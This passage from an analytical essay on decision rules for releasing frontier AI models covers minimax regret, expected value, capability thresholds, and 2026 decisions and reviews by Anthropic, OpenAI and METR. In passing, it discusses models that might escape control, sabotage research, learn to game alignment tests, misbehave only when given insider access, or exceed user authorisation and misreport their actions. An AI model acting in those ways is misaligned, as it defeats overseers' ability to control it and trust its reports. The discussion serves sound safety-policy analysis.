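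A permanent cap would lose the benefits of a safe technology, so the cap has to be adjustable. If the regulator also learns, a cap that rises and falls with the regulator's own evidence gives the best guarantee. The company's assurances should not change the cap, since every company would offer them.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) lets the company learn both by scaling up and by waiting. The best guarantee now comes from limiting how far the technology can grow in each period, with the limit again adjusted to the regulator's evidence. The regulator calculates the path it would choose if it ran the technology itself and uses that path as the limit. A company that goes more slowly than the limit allows has either learned something worrying or wants to keep the option of stopping. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that society does at least as well as it would on the regulator's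 own path.

The 2026 paper also examines whether the regulator would keep to its rule. A rule is time-consistent if, at every later point, no replacement would be at least as good against every possible company and better against some. A rule that pays companies for reaching the limit may offer the same guarantee on the first day, but the regulator would later want to drop the payment because it discourages companies from stopping early. Companies that foresaw this would change their behaviour in advance. When the technology has a finite number of levels, the adjustable speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that gives the best guarantee, so it works even if nobody trusts the regulator to keep promises.

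These are strong results, but they don't remove the need to estimate the probability of harm. The regulator assumes the worst about what the company will learn, but its cap still depends on a single probability that the technology is harmful. In the release example, a regulator who starts at 2 percent would allow Release, and one who starts at 6 percent would stop at Limited release. Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge some tension in combining expected value with worst-case reasoning, and they leave the decision about where to set the limit to democratic deliberation.

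### One rule for thirteen possibilities

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) applies minimax regret to a decision that comes before release. A regulator must divide an AI company's computing power into fixed shares for making models more capable, making them safer and serving customers, before anyone knows how well safety research works. Gan's model covers an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top experts, and catastrophe means a permanent loss of human control. Customers can lose services worth at most 11.5 percent of what they would otherwise get in that period, and no new capability can arrive more than 12 months late.

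Gan lists 13 ways safety research might work. For each one, regret is the probability of catastrophe under the fixed shares minus the lowest probability a regulator who knew which one was true could have achieved. If customers can use all the computing power that research later frees, the rule gives 50 percent to capability research, 14.5 percent to safety research (up from 5 percent without the rule) and the rest to customers.

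| How safety research works | Catastrophe without the rule | Catastrophe with the rule | Regret, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.0% | 58.1% | 0.0 |
| A quarter as productive | 97.9% | 96.8% | 0.0 |
| One and a half times as productive | 51.1% | 30.7% | 0.0 |
| Also makes models more capable | 75.0% | 58.7% | 5.4 |
| Also makes models more capable, and improves as computing power grows | 59.2% | 36.2% | 5.9 |
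| Danger continues after the 18 months | 99.98% | 99.3% | 0.0 |

Regret is zero in the ten cases where safety research has no effect on capability. The same shares are the best ones within the regulator's limits whether or not the research is productive, so the regulator loses nothing by committing early. When safety research also speeds up capability research, the rule delays progress less and costs customers less than the regulator had allowed for, and an informed regulator would have used the difference for more safety.

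The question worth studying before committing is whether safety research advances capabilities, because the answer would cut the largest regret from 5.9 points to zero. Learning whether safety research is unproductive would leave the largest regret at 5.9, since the regulator would choose the same shares either way.

The last row shows a limitation of minimax regret. A rule can have zero regret and still leave a 99 percent chance of catastrophe, because regret measures only the added risk that comes from ignorance, and nothing in that case would have helped much. Gan notes that differences between probabilities close to 100 percent look small, so another measure of harm might rank the rules differently. The results also depend on the choice of cases. If the list of 13 had left out the three in which safety research adds to capabilities, the largest regret would have been zero and the rule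 would have looked flawless.

All the cases make the same assumption about how danger grows with capability, and the 75 percent in the baseline is a forecasting group's judgement. Replacing it with 25 percent lowers the risk in every case but doesn't change who should give up computing power for safety. The conclusion about who should do so is therefore easier to defend than any of the probabilities in the table.

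### One release or a hundred

Suppose a regulator approves any release with at most a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe. One such approval is easy to defend, but if the regulator approves 100 and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe could reach 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent. The total would be the same if ten developers made ten releases each, although each developer would see only its own risk of about 1 percent.

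The total chance of catastrophe depends on how the risks are related. If all 100 models share one safeguard that works for all of them or fails for all of them, the total may stay at 0.1 percent. In any case, it cannot exceed 10 percent. A regulator therefore has to consider what the releases have in common, which a separate limit on each release does not take into account.

A regulator who follows the break-even probabilities in the table could approve 20 independent releases with a 3.4 percent risk each, just below the 3.5 percent threshold, and would face an even chance of at least one catastrophe. Expected value permits this if gains and losses simply add up across releases. But the 3.5 percent threshold assumes that a catastrophe leaves the benefits of later releases intact, and it might not. If a catastrophe wiped out 99 later releases, worth about 60 points each, the loss from Release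 in "unsafe" would rise from 1,000 to nearly 7,000, and the threshold would drop to about 0.45 percent.

Some people conclude that a decision-maker has reason to follow expected value over a long series of choices but not in a single one. An insurer can rely on it because the average over thousands of policies is close to what the company will pay. A developer with one model has no such assurance. With p at 10 percent, Release has an expected value of -10, but the developer will get either 100 or -1000.

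Paul Samuelson examined this intuition in 1963. A colleague had refused a bet on a coin toss that would win $200 or lose $100, but said he would take 100 such bets. Samuelson showed that this is inconsistent for anyone who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to, even though the chance of losing money over the whole series is below one in 2,000. Such a person would refuse the hundredth bet when it came, then the ninety-ninth for the same reason, and so on back to the first. The proof shows that repetition alone can't make a bad bet good, but it does not cover the many people who would accept the single bet if they were richer.

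Followers of Savage reply more directly that his postulates are about consistency and do not depend on long-run averages, so they apply to a single choice as long as the payoffs already express how bad each outcome is. Also, almost any decision can be described as unique or as one of a series, and a licensing agency that decides on dozens of models a year can hardly treat every one as unique.

Long-run averages are least helpful when the stakes are highest. Suppose p is 1 percent for each of 100 independent releases. If losses add up, always choosing Release has about a 98 percent chance of beating always choosing Limited release. But the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63 percent, so the comparison assumes that society can survive a few. If it can't, the long-run average is no better a reason to choose Release than it would be for a single decision.

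Because a release happens only once, one argument for using expected value doesn't apply, but maximin and minimax regret still need their own defence.

### Plans that come undone

A person with a single probability who updates it in the standard way will carry out a plan that was best at the start, but a person who uses a set of probabilities may not. Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, shows how. Suppose someone draws a ball and first says only whether it is yellow. The player wins $100 if it is, and otherwise bets on red or black and wins $100 for a correct guess.

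Before the draw, planning to bet on black amounts to Ellsberg's bet on "black or yellow", and planning to bet on red amounts to "red or yellow", so the lowest-expectation rule selects black. Then the player hears that the ball isn't yellow. The chance of red is now between one third and 1, and the chance of black is between 0 and two thirds, so the rule selects red. The player abandons the plan, despite having allowed for this news when making it.

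The developer who hired an auditor of unknown quality did the same thing. Before the audit, its best plan was to release the model whatever the auditor said, but after hearing either answer it switched to Limited release.

One remedy is for the developer to keep to its original plan, which it could publish in advance, saying what it will do after each test result. But it would later have to follow a plan that its own rule no longer recommends. Another remedy is to foresee the switch and consider only plans that the developer will actually carry out, but this can lead it to refuse free information, as the audit example showed.

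In 2003 the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider described a third approach, which uses only sets of probabilities that cannot produce such reversals. Such a set must combine every credible chance of each piece of news with every credible chance of what follows. For the urn, any chance of yellow from 0 to two thirds must be combined with any chance of red from one third to 1 once yellow is ruled out. The player then chooses red both before and after the news. But the overall chance of red now ranges from one ninth to 1, so the player has to disregard the one known fact about the urn, that exactly a third of the balls are red. A regulator who used this method would be consistent but would ignore good evidence.

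Minimax regret can make a regulator change its plan even without new information. The rule selected Hold when the crash programme of biological defences was among the options. Suppose the offer to fund that programme expires after six months, and nobody has learned anything about the model in that time. Limited release now has the smallest maximum regret again, at 150 compared with 220 for Hold. The regulator would withhold the model for six months and then allow its release to selected users, only because an option it never meant to take had disappeared. It could avoid the switch by still counting the expired programme when it calculates regret, but it would then be withholding the model because of an option that is no longer available.

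## Release rules in practice, 2023 to 2026

AI developers and governments rarely name a decision rule when they release or withhold a model. They publish thresholds, lists of safeguards and reasons for particular decisions, and outsiders have to infer which rule would have led to the same choice.

Most developers' frameworks use capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would require stronger safeguards if a model had them. Anthropic introduced the approach in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. OpenAI's framework, as revised in 2025, has two levels. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to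 severe harm easier, so OpenAI must add safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could create new routes, so OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development.

Developers base release thresholds on capabilities because they can test them. They can observe whether novices complete a difficult laboratory procedure with a model's help, but no test shows how many people will try to start an epidemic. A capability threshold is therefore closest to a plausibility threshold, because it concerns whether a believable path to catastrophe exists, not how likely anyone is to take it.

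### From showing danger to ruling it out

When tests are inconclusive, a developer can wait for evidence that a model is dangerous before adding safeguards, or add them unless the danger has been ruled out. Anthropic added them when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, but it applied its third safety level, ASL-3, because "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible for Claude Opus 4". The ASL-3 protections made the model's weights harder to steal and blocked a narrow set of requests related to weapons.

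Two months later OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks. In the document it published with the launch, OpenAI said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It treated the system as High capability anyway, writing that "we have chosen to take a precautionary approach".

The standard of proof matters most when the evidence leaves a wide range of possible probabilities. Suppose tests show only that p, the chance of "unsafe", is between 1 and 10 percent, and the chance of "costly to withhold" is 10 percent. A regulator who waits for proof of danger uses 1 percent for p and allows Release, following alpha-maxmin with no pessimism. One who wants danger ruled out uses 10 percent and requires Limited release, following the lowest-expectation rule.

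Both companies still released their systems widely, with extra safeguards, instead of moving to Limited release. Adding safeguards sacrifices much less value. Suppose a model with the dangerous capability has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe under ordinary safeguards and a 2 percent chance under extra ones. The extra safeguards also block some legitimate requests, which lowers the value of Release from 100 to 98 when nothing goes wrong. The table shows how likely the dangerous capability has to be before each precaution has a higher expected value than Release with ordinary safeguards.

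| Precaution | Worth taking if the chance of dangerous capability exceeds |
|---|---|
| Release with extra safeguards | 1% |
| Limited release | 18% |
| Hold | 51% |

No test can reduce the chance of a dangerous capability to zero, so a developer needs a threshold below which it stops saying that it "cannot rule out" the capability. The table suggests that this threshold should depend on the precaution. A remaining chance of 5 percent is a good reason to add a filter that blocks few legitimate requests, but a poor reason to withhold the model from everyone. If the loss from the extra safeguards were 20 points instead of 2, the threshold in the first row would rise to about 10 percent. A developer that uses "cannot rule out" for all three precautions omits information that outsiders need to check its decision.

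The example also shows that these decisions must depend on probabilities, even when nobody states them. The extra safeguards reduce the probability of a catastrophe but not its severity. Release still has a worst payoff of -1000 and a largest regret of 1000, so adding the safeguards doesn't change what maximin or minimax regret recommends. A company that believes better safeguards justify a wide release can't be following either rule.

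### Acceptance criteria and safety margins

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for companies to decide in advance what level of risk would stop them from developing or releasing a model. Signing is voluntary and gives a company a way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Under the safety and security chapter, which covers the most advanced models, a signatory defines measurable tiers for each serious risk, based on the model's capabilities and, if it chooses, other measures such as estimates of the risk itself. It then decides which tiers are acceptable, and develops or releases the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards, restrict access, or withdraw the model.

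The signatory must also leave a safety margin to allow for tests that miss some of what a model can do, improvements in the model after the assessment, and people getting around the safeguards. In the release example, a developer might halve the 3.5 percent threshold for Release and require an estimate of p below about 1.8 percent. A decision to release would then still be right if the true chance were almost twice the estimate. If the estimate is accurate, the developer gives up at most about 16 points of expected value by using the margin.

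The Code's margin requirement resembles info-gap analysis, because the margin specifies how large an error the decision must withstand. It also has the same weakness, since the Code requires an "appropriate" margin without fixing its size, and the company must estimate how wrong its own tests might be. Still, a margin that the company writes down before testing is much easier to criticise than a judgement it makes the week before a launch.

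### The pause that depended on rivals

Anthropic originally committed to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It rolled this commitment back when it updated its policy in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists a critic's charges against the company, including that it abandoned unilateral commitments to slow or stop if it can't provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

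The old commitment worked like a severity threshold, because it applied regardless of what anyone else did. The new position takes into account what rivals will do. Suppose a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, so that nine tenths of the harm in the "unsafe" case would happen anyway. The developer's choice then adds only 100 points of loss under Release, 15 under Limited release and nothing under Hold. The break-even probability between Release and Limited release rises from 3.5 to about 27 percent.

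The arithmetic is correct if the rival's release is inevitable. But the rival can make the same calculation, and two developers who each treat the other's release as certain will both release models that neither would have released alone. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Provisions like these give every developer a reason to watch for the least careful one. A regulator that can bind all developers doesn't face this problem.

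### Six decisions in 2026

The frameworks had their hardest tests in 2026.

| When | Decision | Closest option in the example |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations | Limited release |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 for general use with added safeguards | Release |
| June 12 | The US government forces Anthropic to withdraw two models, until July 1 | Hold |
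| June 26 | OpenAI offers GPT-5.6 only to customers the government has cleared | Limited release |
| August | OpenAI pauses some work on its Astra model | Hold |
| Late September | OpenAI halts the roll-out of a new model | Hold |

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of a leap in its ability to hack software. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to organisations that could use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. This is very close to Limited release in the example, where the selected users include most of the defenders. It is less clear how dangerous a general release would have been. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was in practice at finding them.

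Anthropic gave a reason for the restriction but no decision rule, so we have to infer one. Minimax regret selects Limited release, as does the lowest-expectation rule if the highest credible p is between 3.5 and 37 percent. Under maximin, Anthropic would have kept the model in-house. The decision is good evidence that Anthropic took the harm from withholding seriously, but it shows little else about the company's reasoning because too many rules lead to the same choice.

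Two months later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. This limits access by request instead of by user, and it can preserve most of the benefit. Suppose a release with such safeguards has payoffs of 90 in "safe", -300 in "unsafe" and 80 in "costly to withhold". With the usual 10 percent chance of "costly to withhold", it has a higher expected value than both Release and Limited release when p is between about 1.5 and 12 percent. Limited release is still the better choice under minimax regret, because its maximum regret is 150, compared with 300 for the release with safeguards. The June decision is therefore more consistent with a rule that uses probabilities than with minimax regret, unless Anthropic thought that its safeguards would also limit the damage if they failed.

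Outside evidence about the strongest model was limited at the time. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic announced together with Fable 5, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could do, and the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the trend from earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic. It said that a more confident assessment would take more time, more tests and more information from the company. A developer strictly required to rule out danger could hardly have relied on the tests alone.

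Three days after the Fable release, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on July 1, so the government had in effect imposed Hold for 19 days. That fits both maximin and a very different rule, which is to wait for more information and then allow Release. Outsiders can't tell which rule the government followed, because as of early November the administration was refusing to disclose information about its framework for testing models. The episode shows that a government can reverse a release as long as the weights stay with the developer.

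The government's other intervention that month led to Limited release. OpenAI agreed to restrict GPT-5.6 to customers that the US government had cleared first (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). The concern was cybersecurity. OpenAI planned the wider launch for July 9, about two weeks later (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). The government chose the users this time, whereas Anthropic had chosen them for Mythos Preview. This matters because the low loss from Limited release in the example depends on how well the users are chosen, and nobody published the clearance criteria in a form that outsiders could compare with Anthropic's.

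OpenAI came closest to stating its rule in August. It paused activities involving Astra because its tests showed large advances in hacking and it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" (MacRumors, *OpenAI Delays Next Major AI Model 'Astra' Over Critical Hacking Concerns*, 2026). Earlier models had reached only the High level. The company's framework requires safeguards during development for Critical capability, so it called for action well before any release. The pause lasted two weeks and was the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of development over safety, according to Fortune (2026).

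By the time OpenAI described the pause, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was treating Astra as having met the critical threshold, according to Fortune's paraphrase. Either further testing had confirmed this, or "cannot rule out" had been restated as "yes." The framework requires the same safeguards in both cases, but the difference matters to anyone trying to estimate p from the announcement. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic was insisting at the time that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. By late September, both companies had reported slowing part of their training to improve safety.

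OpenAI halted the September rollout over concerns about the model's behaviour rather than its capability, specifically whether it stayed within what its user had authorised and accurately reported what it had done. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, the AI researcher Fazl Barez said that OpenAI had not publicly defined these terms. We can infer that OpenAI would release the model once it passed a pass-or-fail threshold. That resembles testing first, which is the best choice under every rule if the test is good enough. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the test that exposed a problem doesn't necessarily remove the problem.

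Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's in London, found it strange that anyone debated the halt, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison supports withholding a model that fails a basic requirement. It is less help in deciding how reliable a model must be to pass, because carmakers can measure how often brakes fail and how many people die as a result. Baronchelli added that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

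### Agreeing that risk is low, for different reasons

Almost all these decisions depended on the developer's own account of its evidence. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the most detailed tests of such accounts.

The first, published in May 2026, covered the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) agreed with the claim but rejected much of the argument for it. Anthropic had relied on a survey of people who used the model, which METR thought was too small and too coarse to establish much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the claim on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of what people had learned since the model's release, including the results of METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model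 had automated research in an important field.

This is a reasonable way to judge a model already in use, but a developer can't use it to decide whether to release one, because the reassuring evidence came partly from the release. If the danger is a sudden catastrophe, the developer needs an argument that doesn't rely on seeing what happens after release.

Anthropic's second report, published in August, raised the stated risk from misalignment (models pursuing ends their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the 186-page document, adds that the company had revised its assessment of known chemical and biological threats. It had discovered an eleven-month gap in the filters meant to block dangerous requests.

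Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the argument about misalignment into eight main claims. Two of these are that severe misalignment is very unlikely to affect all of a model's behaviour without the company knowing, and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it does. These phrases are as hard to act on as "low". Suppose "very unlikely" means 5 percent, "somewhat likely" means 60 percent, and a model misaligned in this way would cause a catastrophe without safeguards. The remaining risk is then 2 percent. Changing "very unlikely" to 10 percent raises the remaining risk to 4 percent, which is above the break-even for Release.

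Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

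METR's agreement that the risk was low gave some support for keeping the July models in use but almost none for releasing the next one, because it rested on the models' limited ability to do damage. That argument no longer holds for a more capable model. If the risk had been low because the safeguards worked, a more capable successor with the same safeguards might have been fairly safe too.

The October review was also limited, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. METR had much more access for a third review, in November. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but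 found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

METR had greater access, but the public still could not check the result. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a legitimate reason, and METR could still publish its main conclusions. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as Anthropic's honesty.

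### When holding back is not safe

In November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

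The release table assumes that holding the model back avoids any loss, since Hold has a payoff of 0 in the "unsafe" state. Suppose instead that using the model in-house adds a loss of 200 in that state, because the model might escape control or sabotage the research it is helping with. If the developer will use the model in-house whether or not it releases it, all three options lose 200 more in that state. The break-even probabilities then don't change, and the release decision does nothing to reduce the new danger.

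To reduce it, the developer needs a fourth option, shelving the model and not using it even internally. Suppose shelving has a value of 0 in "unsafe" and 30 less than Hold in the other two states, because the company loses the model's help with its own work. Shelving then has the highest expected value once p passes about 25 percent, and Hold is never best. A framework that applies only to releases leaves this option out. Mowshowitz reports this kind of criticism of a separate compliance framework Anthropic adopted, that it contains no binding rules on internal use. Amodei defended that framework too on grounds of flexibility.

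The internal use that worries people most is building the next model. If each model speeds up the development of its successor, a process called recursive self-improvement, development might accelerate faster than anyone can check it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for developers to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. It would also make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger new model in research on its successor. He described this delay as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop".

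Amodei also argues in his essay that it is a mistake to picture AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers can change that chance. He is right, and the value of extra safeguards depends on it. But a developer still has to judge how far its precautions have lowered that chance, and METR's reviews suggest that nobody can yet do so with much confidence. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, but he states no threshold for that decision.

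As a first step, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days in total and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays would be this short because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about the 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposed that six more generations of models might be enough to reach a critical level, in which case the waits would add only 84 days even if all research stopped during each one.

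Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which would require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. They disagree mostly about how long it would take to learn how to make very capable AI safe. A series of modest delays could provide a useful part of that time if a year or two is enough, but almost none of it if the work takes decades.

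The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel accepted the idea of a wait but proposed starting it only when the company releases the model to the public. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) summarises the argument that releasing a powerful model is risky but using it to build its successor is riskier, so a company that isn't confident enough to release the model should not use it to build the next one.

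Patel's argument is consistent with Price's rule that a worse failure has to be less likely. Its weakness is that public release and internal research use can fail in different ways. Mythos Preview was dangerous to release because strangers might have used it for hacking, but that is no reason to think it would sabotage Anthropic's research. Under Patel's rule, Anthropic would have had to either release the model to everyone or not use it for research on its successor.

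Patel's argument from incentives is stronger. He cites an estimate in a leaked investor letter that Anthropic's own staff and systems now account for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10 percent in the first half of the year. If a company can get most of the value of a model without releasing it, the public will know less and less about what the strongest models can do. Starting the clock at release would give the company a reason to keep the gap between what those models can do and what the public knows small.

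Patel also expects a period of public use without incident to provide a lot of evidence that the model is safe for research. AdamYedidia is less convinced, and the doubt seems justified. Public use would probably expose a model that often ignores its instructions, but it would be much less likely to expose one that misbehaves only when it has the access and opportunity that a company's own researchers give it.

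### Thresholds without a decision rule

METR's November review shows most clearly why a capability threshold is an imperfect substitute for a threshold on risk. Models that had plausibly crossed the early warning line still posed a low risk of catastrophe. A model just below the line can also pose a high risk if it has weak safeguards and a billion users. A capability threshold works well as a signal for the developer to investigate further, but less well as the final test for release, because it leaves out how well the safeguards work, how many people will try to misuse the model, and how bad the result would be.

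*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) compares AI developers' practices with established risk management. Safety standards in other industries define risk by the probability and severity of harm, and organisations that follow them are supposed to set their criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage. AI companies often revise theirs as they go. Anthropic's August report, for instance, lists changes made since the previous report to its thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Such changes may well be improvements, since early thresholds were often vague, but a threshold does not really bind a company that can change it when its models get close.

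Companies also judge their own evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks proposals for outside auditors to verify safety claims are premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on them. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own procedure, but that helps little if nobody knows whether the procedure detects the danger. Cotra wants the evidence itself to be public.

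Ziosi and colleagues list risk acceptance and deployment decisions among the areas with unsolved problems, but do not propose solutions. One of those problems is the choice of decision method, and better tests would not solve it. Suppose a developer, an evaluator and a regulator agree on everything in the release example and put p between 1 and 10 percent. They could still reach different decisions by using different rules. Alpha-maxmin with a pessimism weight of 0.2 selects Release, the lowest-expectation rule selects Limited release, and maximin selects Hold.
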